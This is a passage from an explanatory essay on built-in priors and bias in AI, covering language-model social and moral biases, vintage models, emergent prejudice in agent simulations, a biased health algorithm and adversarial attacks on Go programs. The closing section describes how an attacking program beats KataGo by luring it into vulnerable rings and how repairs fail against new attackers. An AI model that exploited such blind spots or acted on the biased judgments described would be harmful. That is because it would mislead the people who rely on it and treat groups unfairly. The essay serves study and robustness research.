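Algorithms $a$, representational formats $r$, and knowledge $k$ are built in, while $e$ is experience. In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be near zero.

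Marcus, a psychologist, argues that AlphaGo Zero was far from a system without priors. Besides the rules and the shape of the board, its programmers gave it tree search, a procedure for working through moves and replies, and convolution, a network design that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image or on a board. They also made a decision the program could not have made for itself, using the symmetries of the Go board in training but leaving them out for chess, where rotating the board would change the game.

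DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero, since it had neither the rules nor tree search. Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to this additional structure. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and never reported the failure, but he offers no evidence. He also predicted that a system that could play both kinds of game would probably need more built-in machinery than either one had. MuZero, released in 2019, partly contradicts him, because it mastered both Go and Atari games with less built-in knowledge of the rules than AlphaGo Zero, though it kept the tree search.

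People also choose the environment and the reward, even when developers use an existing game. People invented Go and decided what counts as winning. Developers who trained an agent in a simulated town would have to decide whether the residents could come to harm and whether harm lowered the reward.

Even the choice of question can carry an assumption. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) criticises the idea that data-driven systems are "theory-free". Developers who train a network to detect future criminals from their faces assume that faces contain this information, and cleaning up the photographs won't remove that assumption.

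Finally, someone decides when to stop training. If DeepMind had stopped training AlphaGo Zero after 47 hours, when it still favoured a corner sequence that professionals use, its corner play would have seemed more human.

Human choices are even harder to spot in systems that learn from images without labels. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that people took the photographs and chose which ones to include. A web search for "cup" returns many pictures with the handle on the right, and a search for "tiger" returns mostly centred animals in familiar poses. A network trained on such images learns these conventions even without labels.

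The training method adds assumptions of its own. Many methods alter an image, for instance by flipping it left to right, and train the network to treat both versions as the same thing. That works for most objects, but it is harmful for road signs, where a flip can reverse the meaning. Lao also reports that DINO, a widely used family of image networks, got worse on a standard test when its training data grew to include more general scenes without one main object. (The test itself uses pictures with one main object, which may explain part of the drop.)

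These photographs are human data by the definition used here. A robot that collected its own images would escape the photographers' habits, but its engineers would still decide where it went and which differences between images it should ignore. Lao accepts that some useful priors come from geometry or motion instead of human taste, and that learning without assumptions is neither possible nor desirable. He objects that researchers often leave their assumptions unstated.

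### What people bring to a new game

An experiment with video games gives some idea of how much priors help. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then changed the game's appearance to make different kinds of prior knowledge useless, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and did not tell them the goal.

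| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
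| All these kinds of visual knowledge masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. When Dubey and colleagues masked everything at once, players moved around almost at random, and many gave up even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Turning the game on its side or reversing the controls had a smaller effect, and players took about three minutes on average.

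Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent that started from scratch, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. In an early comparison on a simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The agent needed about 4 million either way, because it had no prior knowledge of objects like princesses and ladders to rely on.

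But one change did hurt the agent. It needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which builds in the assumption that similar-looking things behave alike. If they are right, the supposedly blank agent was relying on a prior. The evidence is fairly thin, since the results average five runs per version and include only runs that succeeded. The agent also had a built-in reward for curiosity, and a standard method without one did not come close to finishing after 10 million steps.

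Priors can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. This ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The players' priors did not all come from other people. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months of age, before they can read or follow instructions. So the experiment shows that prior knowledge saves a lot of trial and error, but not that an AI has to get it from human data. An agent might learn much of it in earlier tasks and reuse it in later ones, an approach Dubey and colleagues suggest.

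### What "without human priors" can mean

A system can learn without any record of human behaviour or judgment, and its designers can remove hand-built knowledge piece by piece, as DeepMind did between AlphaGo and MuZero. If the system keeps learning from one task to the next, most of its later priors may come from its own experience. But it has to start with some priors, and its initial design, environment and reward have to come from outside it.

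Lao proposes that researchers who claim their systems learn without labels publish a short list of what they relied on, including any pretrained network, the source and selection of the data, and the differences that training taught the network to ignore. The same list, plus the reward and the stopping rule, would make claims about learning from scratch easier to judge. For example, it would distinguish AlphaGo Zero from "zero data" methods that begin with a pretrained language model.

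These priors also differ in whether they can pass on human prejudice. The managers' estimates in the earlier example reflected an opinion about whether women can run a building site. Convolution encodes no such opinion, and neither does a reward function that counts only wins at Go. But a reward function that scores job candidates by how closely they resemble past employees could reproduce a firm's old prejudices, even if its managers provided no written judgments.

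## Which human biases do models take over from their training data?

Language models learn both social prejudices and errors of judgment from human text. Some of these biases are stronger in models than in people, others are weaker, and a few biases that researchers have found in models have no obvious human source.

### Prejudice in the statistics of words

Psychologists often measure prejudice with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Most people sort "tulip" faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words. Many people show a similar pattern for race or gender, even if they sincerely say they treat everyone alike.

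In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) looked for the same patterns in GloVe, a program trained on a large collection of web pages. Unlike a chatbot, GloVe only turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word embedding, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. If each list is an arrow in space, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

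Their word-embedding association test uses these similarities in place of reaction times. If $A$ is a set of pleasant words and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones, the association of a word $w$ is

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

To compare a set of flowers $X$ with a set of insects $Y$, the test calculates an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\operatorname*{SD}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w)}$$

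SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. Suppose "rose" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the pleasant words and 0.2 to the unpleasant ones, so its association is 0.3. If "daisy" and "butterfly" both score 0.1 and "wasp" scores −0.1, the flowers average 0.2 and the insects 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.14, so $d$ is about 1.4. A value of 0 would mean no difference, and with groups of equal size the value can't exceed 2.

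Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of human biases this way, from the harmless preference for flowers to prejudices about race and gender. They also built a companion test that compares the embeddings with real statistics. They found that the associations between occupations and gender reflected how many women worked in those occupations, and they found a similar match for first names.

So the same procedure recovered both prejudices and facts. GloVe could not separate them, because both were regularities in how people use words. The link between "nurse" and words for women is partly accurate information about who works as a nurse, while the link between names common among Black Americans and unpleasant words is a prejudice.

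Narayanan announced the paper's first draft in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, where he wrote that AI trained on language would inevitably absorb its biases. Dropping "necessarily" from the published title was wise, because experiments on existing text can show that it contains these biases, but not that all possible text would.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a long debate over whether the Implicit Association Test reveals private attitudes or only associations that people pick up automatically from their surroundings. GloVe has no attitudes, yet it reproduced the pattern the test finds in people, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

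### Chatbots that pass the obvious tests

Developers now train chatbots to avoid prejudiced remarks, and on direct questions this has largely worked. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 several standard tests. Some questions about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, so a prejudiced reader might have guessed. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

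Bai and colleagues then tried something less direct. They gave a model a shuffled list of words, some about weddings and some about offices, and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, give the scoring rule, which for this example is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J_w}{J_w + J_o} + \frac{B_o}{B_w + B_o} - 1$$

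$J_w$ and $J_o$ are the numbers of wedding and office words that the model paired with Julia, and $B_w$ and $B_o$ are the same counts for Ben. If Julia gets five of the seven wedding words and two of the seven office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 \approx 0.43$. The score is 1 if Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben gets all the office words, and 0 if both kinds of words are split evenly.

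They ran tests like this on eight models from 2023 and 2024, using more than 33,000 different prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a bias on 19 of the 21. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", a more extreme split than people usually produce. Larger models tended to score higher for bias than smaller ones.

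A word list can't show whether a model uses a stereotype or has only learned about it, since a sociologist who studies prejudice could fill in the list the same way. Bai and colleagues therefore also had the models make decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It recommended the White candidate for the executive post more often.

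The models' decisions were also biased on 19 of the 21 topics, though less strongly than their word associations. The models refused to answer about a fifth of the decision questions and none of the word lists. The decisions are better evidence of discrimination than the word associations, but the researchers designed the questions to look harmless and to force a comparison between two people. A model that fails this test might still treat candidates equally when it assesses them one at a time.

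Some biases ran in an unexpected direction. The models in this study favoured gay candidates, for instance. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas about people from different groups, in 50,400 trials, and found that open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups than closed ones did. These results would be surprising if models simply copied the average prejudice of their training text. Later training may have pushed some of them past equal treatment.

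### Where bias has fallen

Apsel and Jones repeated the word-association test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias before. They ran each test 50 times with the model answering directly and 50 times with it writing out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer.

| Models | Average bias, direct answer | Average bias after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (direct) and o3 (reasoning) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
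| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The fall was large for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but Google's and Meta's showed no reliable change. The comparison is more reliable for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same Anthropic model. For OpenAI they had to compare two different models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

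Reasoning seems to have changed how the models used the associations without removing them. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but which people mostly use about bad things, as in "cause damage". Reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for these words. Among the social biases, the link between race and guilt, a notorious stereotype, weakened most. The link between skin tone and unpleasant words, where "dark" and "light" have other meanings, weakened least. Perhaps reasoning helps a model recognise a question about prejudice and apply what it learned in later training. That would explain why reasoning does little for associations that nobody has trained the model to avoid.

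Apsel and Jones mention earlier studies in which reasoning increased bias on some direct tests, so asking a model to think longer doesn't reliably reduce it.

### Errors in moral judgment

Models also make errors unrelated to social groups. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine because it has a small risk, even though the disease is more dangerous.

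*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set a person's own interests against the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. The models usually recommended doing nothing when an action would break a moral rule but lead to a better result overall, and they did so more often than people.

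The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports a preregistered follow-up with 490 participants, which found the omission bias again and also a bias towards answering "no". Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I tell my sister what I saw?" An adviser with omission bias would tend to answer no. If the question were "Should I keep it from my sister?", the same adviser would tend to answer yes, since that also means doing nothing. Most of the models leaned towards "no" with both kinds of wording, so their advice depended on how the question was put. People and GPT-4o didn't show this second bias.

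The researchers then tried more ordinary dilemmas. PsyPost reports that the models still had both biases, while the human participants had neither. The yes–no bias is therefore hard to call inherited, and the models showed even the omission bias in dilemmas where the people tested did not.

Tests like these are sensitive to small details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about the moral judgments of language models therefore don't hold up. Cheung and colleagues partly avoid this problem by varying the wording themselves, which should reveal effects such as the yes–no bias. A single score for a model's "moral views" is suspect if nobody has varied the question.

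### Which stage of training is responsible?

An AI trained without human text would avoid the source of these biases if they came only from pretraining, but it might still pick them up if they came from the later stages that turn a base model into a chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that models pick up bias during pretraining. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models wrote more favourably about their "own" group and more harshly about outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did. The bias was there before the models were trained as assistants, and later training may have reduced it.

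Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a more direct experiment on errors of judgment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers finetune pretrained models on such collections to teach them to follow instructions. OLMo is usually finetuned on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan, but they trained all four combinations, three times each with different random settings.

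They then tested the resulting models for 32 biases. Thirty of the tests came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). A typical one measures anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate. The model decides what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. In one version, it is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If its answer is higher in this version, it gets a positive score.

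Each model has a list of 32 scores, and the distance between two models' lists measures how much their biases differ. If the biases came from the instruction data, swapping that data should swap the biases, and models with the same instruction data should be close together. If they came from pretraining, models that began as OLMo should stay close together whatever instruction data they were later trained on.

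| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked better. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in models that others had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases and that finetuning makes smaller adjustments.

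Models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models that shared it. OLMo and T5 also have different network designs, so some of the effect could come from their inductive biases rather than their training text. The result with Llama 2 and Mistral reduces this concern because their designs are much more alike, but it doesn't show which human texts, if any, caused the biases.

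Another of their results complicates the conclusion. Before finetuning, both models had almost no belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After finetuning, the score on valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo, while the score on invalid arguments rose in both models. Itzhak and colleagues think that pretraining leaves a hidden bias that finetuning brings out.

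A base model might show little bias simply because it barely follows the question. It would then answer more or less at random, and random answers have no consistent bias, so its low score would be a sign of incompetence. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

Cheung and colleagues came to a different conclusion about moral choices. They compared models with and without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the omission and yes–no biases.

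The two studies may both be right, because they addressed different questions. Itzhak and colleagues replaced one set of instructions with another, so all the models they grouped had some finetuning. Their method can show why one finetuned model differs from another, but not which biases finetuning gave to all of them. Comparing models with and without chatbot training can identify those biases, but it reveals less about what pretraining contributed.

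Bias from later training can still come from human data. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers preferred advice that avoided drastic steps, for example, training on their ratings could strengthen omission bias. But some biases are hard to trace to any human opinion:

- Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed language models pairs of pitches for comparable items, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items included products and academic papers. The models chose the machine-written pitch more often than people did, so better writing alone probably doesn't explain the preference.
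- Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, found that models can form new social biases while they make decisions. An employer could do the same by hiring one person from each of two equally able groups, seeing one of them fail, and never hiring from that group again.

The two studies show that removing every human prejudice from the training text might not produce an unbiased model. The models in both had learned from human text, so neither study shows how a model trained without it would behave.

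### Models trained only on old texts

In Silver's flat-Earth example, a language model cut off from the world can't escape the errors of its sources. Several models trained only on old texts offer a partial test of this. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, the instruction doesn't reliably remove what the model knows about later events.

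*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the best documented of these "vintage" models. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English published before 1931. The texts include books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model of the same design that learned from today's web.

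Many of talkie's answers are what one would expect from a model with no training data after 1930. It describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

Levine and colleagues also measured the probability that talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar test of TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cut-off, on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old texts assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-off, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, assigned about the same probability to events from every period.

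These tests confirm that a model's picture of the world depends on its training texts. They are weaker evidence about false beliefs, because not knowing that something happened is different from believing something untrue.

There is less evidence about moral views. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its sources and may produce offensive answers, but they give no measurements. *TimeCapsule* (2026) maps the word associations in a model trained on British texts from 1800 to 1875, and concludes that the model preserves the period's prejudices about empire and gender. This is plausible, given what Caliskan and colleagues found in modern text. A stronger test would be to ask a vintage model and a matching model trained on modern text the same questions about prejudice. Levine and colleagues built a suitable pair, but used it to compare abilities.

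Even a model that perfectly reproduced the prejudices in its texts might not represent the people of the time. *Chronologic* (2026) notes that written records are a biased sample of what people did, and that it is unclear whether modelling texts also models the minds behind them. In 1870, a factory owner was more likely to publish an opinion than his workers were. The texts also come from many decades. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) explains that 1930 is only the latest date in talkie's library.

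Modern ideas can also get into a model trained on old text. An old book may have a recent introduction, and a scan may carry the wrong date. Talkie's makers filtered its training data, but some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany still got through. To turn the model into a chatbot, they used old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but they also used a current Claude model to judge its answers. After this training, an earlier version answered in bulleted lists, which were uncommon in 1930. The chatbot's opinions are therefore a less reliable guide to the period than the base model's.

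To test Silver's claim fully, researchers would need to see whether a vintage model can reason beyond its sources. Levine and colleagues tried a simple version of this test by showing vintage models a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asking them to write new ones. One model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

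The models got better at such tasks as they got larger, but every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. They did far worse than models trained on the modern web, which contains much code. So they can apply an old idea, such as reversing an operation, to something new, but this is far from overturning a belief that all their sources share.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test, which is whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test suits Silver's claim well because some of the evidence against Newton's theory of gravity was already in print. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than the theory predicts. But if talkie or a similar model failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because these models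 are small and still struggle with short computer programs.

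## Do systems that learn from scratch avoid bias?

A system that never learns from human data can't copy a prejudice from that data. But it may pick up a prejudice from the agents it learns among, or from the measurements that serve as its reward. It may also make systematic mistakes about situations that never came up in its training.

### Judging partners by colour

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone chooses people by a visible trait because the quality that matters is harder to see. For example, an employer who can't tell which applicants are reliable might choose by postcode, without disliking anyone. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested whether reinforcement learning agents trained without human examples would do the same.

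In the game, six players pair up and row across a river to reach apples, the reward. If both partners paddle, the boat moves quickly. If one flails, it moves slowly, and a partner who is paddling loses points. Every player is either purple or teal and wears a small badge that identifies it for one episode, which lasts two or eight races. A learner can see colour at a glance, but to use the badges it has to remember who rowed well.

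The learner trained with companions from a community of 20 programs, ten that paddled and ten that flailed. Ten were purple and ten teal. The researchers varied only how colour and rowing went together, in 11 steps, from all the purple players paddling and all the teal ones flailing to the reverse. In the balanced community, half of each colour paddled.

They then tested each learner for 50 episodes among strangers whose colour gave no clue to their rowing. Their discrimination index is

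$$D = |P_{pc} - P_{tc}| + |P_{pd} - P_{td}| - |P_{pc} - P_{pd}| - |P_{tc} - P_{td}|$$

where $P_{pc}$ is the number of times the learner shared a boat with a purple player who paddled (a cooperator), $P_{td}$ the number of times with a teal player who flailed (a defector), and so on. Suppose a learner rowed with 18 purple paddlers, 16 purple flailers, 4 teal paddlers and 2 teal flailers. The index is $14 + 14 - 2 - 2 = 24$, which means that it chose mainly by colour. A learner that chose mainly by rowing would have a negative score. Random choice usually gives a score between −10 and 10, and choosing only one colour gives 28 to 48.

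| Learner has memory | Races per episode | Average index, first race | Average index, last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Scores depended heavily on the training community, which these averages don't show. Learners from the balanced community had slightly negative scores in the last race, so they had no colour prejudice. Scores rose roughly in line with the strength of the link between colour and rowing. Learners from the most biased communities all discriminated by colour, some about as strongly as the game allowed.

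In those communities colour really had predicted rowing. The learners picked up a true pattern and went on applying it where it was false, even though they could see how everyone rowed. It would have paid them to look. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the first partner is a good rower, $R$ the reward for rowing with a good partner, $S$ the reward for rowing with a bad one, and $k$ the number of races. A player who always chooses by colour and never reacts to what happens can expect

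$$k\left(\rho R + (1-\rho)S\right)$$

while a player who watches everyone in the first race and picks only good rowers afterwards can expect

$$(k-1)R + \rho R + (1-\rho)S$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, $R = 3$, $S = 0$ and eight races, that is 12 against 22.5. Yet even the learners with memory behaved more like the first player than the second. Rewarding good results doesn't guarantee that a learner will give up an easy clue for a better one.

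The experiment by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues shows that agents without human data will learn a prejudice if their surroundings support it, and will keep it when the surroundings change. The researchers created the link between colour and rowing themselves, so the experiment doesn't show agents inventing a prejudice.

### Prejudice that starts from zero

*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) describes another simulation, in which 100 simple agents could help one another and no group behaved worse than any other at the start. An agent that helped lost 70% as much as the recipient gained. Agents earned a reputation between −5 and +5, and the rule that came to dominate was to help anyone whose reputation was at least as good as one's own.

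Each agent also had a prejudice level $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. When it met an outsider with reputation $r$, it acted as if that reputation were

$$r(1-\alpha)$$

For example, an agent with a reputation of 3 would help an insider with a reputation of 4. If its prejudice level were 0.5, it would treat an outsider's reputation of 4 as a 2 and refuse to help. Insiders were agents that shared its fixed trait, such as nationality, and its level of prejudice.

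After every 5,000 games, some agents copied the strategies of more successful ones, with occasional random changes. This is simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning, but it also uses no human data. All the agents started with a prejudice level of zero. Within 10,000 generations, prejudice had spread, and agents mostly dealt with and copied members of their own group. Prejudiced agents avoided the losses from helping outsiders and kept a good reputation within their own group, while unprejudiced agents helped outsiders who gave nothing back.

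The amount of prejudice depended heavily on how the groups mixed. It stayed low when more than about 80% of agents' dealings were with outsiders, and it fell when agents copied from the whole population. Two groups of 90 and 10 agents produced much more prejudice than two equal groups, because a profitable prejudice spread quickly through the small group and then reached the large one. When everyone began fully prejudiced, dividing the population into more groups reduced prejudice, but only if nine in ten dealings were with outsiders.

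Whitaker and colleagues conclude that prejudice doesn't require sophisticated human thinking. That seems right, but the rules of their simulation somewhat favored prejudice. An agent's prejudice level could not fall below zero, so the first random changes could only make agents more prejudiced. An agent could also refuse to help an outsider without losing standing in its own group if the outsider's discounted reputation was lower than its own. The researchers report that there would have been less prejudice if helping had required a smaller sacrifice. So the simulation is good evidence that prejudice can arise without human examples, but weak evidence about how often it would.

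### Biases that appear only in groups

Groups of language model agents can show biases that a test of a single agent misses. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran groups of 24 agents that all used the same model. In each step, two random agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on a single letter by round 15. The fourth model took longer.

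Some letters won far more often than others, although they were interchangeable and each should have won equally often. The favourites differed from model to model. But agents from two of the models showed no significant preference in their first choices, before they had any history.

A simpler game with only two letters, M and Q, helps to explain this. After two failed rounds, M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An agent with no preference would have chosen M in the first case as often as Q in the second. So the single model did have a bias, but it appeared only once the model had past rounds in its memory. Repeated play then spread the favoured letter through the group.

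The models may have been repeating material from their training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this strategy doesn't specify which letter should win. That is fair, but the preference for M could still come from human text, where some letters are more common than others. The experiment therefore can't show what agents trained from scratch would do.

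Testing agents one at a time isn't enough. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), interaction can strengthen a model's existing bias, create a new one, or override what the single model prefers. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of three models in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew, while the model's own leaning tended to have less effect. This matters for Silver's plan to have agents learn together in simulations, because an agent that seems fair by itself might not stay fair in a group.

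### Measurements that carry old prejudices

In the boat race, the experimenters decided that colour would predict rowing. Outside the laboratory, past discrimination can create a similar pattern, which a system may learn from accurate measurements.

US health systems use software to find patients who need extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. The program covers 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*. It gave each patient a risk score by predicting the future cost of their care. It predicted costs accurately, but among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

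A simplified formula shows how an accurate prediction can be unfair. Suppose that

$$C = aN$$

where $C$ is the cost of a patient's care, $N$ is what the care they need would cost, and $a$ is the share of it that they actually get. Let $a$ be 1 for White patients and 0.7 for Black patients (these figures are invented). A White patient who needs \$8,500 of care costs \$8,500, and a Black patient who needs \$10,000 of care costs \$7,000. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above \$8,000, it takes the White patient and turns away the Black patient, who is sicker. More data would only make the program surer of the \$7,000.

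Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias. For every 1,000 patients selected, that is 465 Black patients instead of 177.

This program learned from medical records, not from scratch. But Silver and Sutton list cost and health metrics among the possible grounded rewards. An agent that learned by trial and error to reduce spending would find the biggest savings among the patients on whom the health system already spends most. It could therefore neglect the same people this program did, even if it had never read prejudiced text. Using completion dates as a reward would cause the same problem at a building firm that understaffed women's teams.

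A better measurement can remove much of this kind of bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, and a program that predicted illness directly would probably have been fairer. But people are diagnosed only if they see a doctor, and many never have their blood pressure taken. Whoever designs the reward has to know about these gaps, because the measurements alone don't reveal them.

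### Blind spots in Go

Go has neither problem, because it involves no social groups and nobody disputes who won. Learning from scratch should therefore produce sound judgment in Go if it does so anywhere.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, but with some hand-built features. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies. It trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than any human.

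The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. More thinking time helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

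One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs the same way.

KataGo's misjudgment of rings is a systematic error, but not one inherited from humans, since even novices can easily learn to avoid it. A plausible explanation is that KataGo practised against copies of itself, which had the same flaw and so rarely exploited it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends with a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training evidently doesn't reach that point.

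KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. After further training, it won 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this repair and two others:

| Repair | Effect on known attacks | Result against a newly trained attacker |
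|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings, up to May 2024 | Good defence against the original attacker | Lost 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | Won nearly all games against earlier attackers | Lost 42% of games with deep search, and 81% to another attacker with less search |
| A different network design, without convolution | Lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker | Lost 78% of games |

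The repairs made attacks require more computing power, and one of the new attackers almost never won when its opponent searched deeply. Still, none of the three repairs gave KataGo a human player's understanding of rings. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, so the programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. These results go up to May 2024, and later versions of KataGo may do better.

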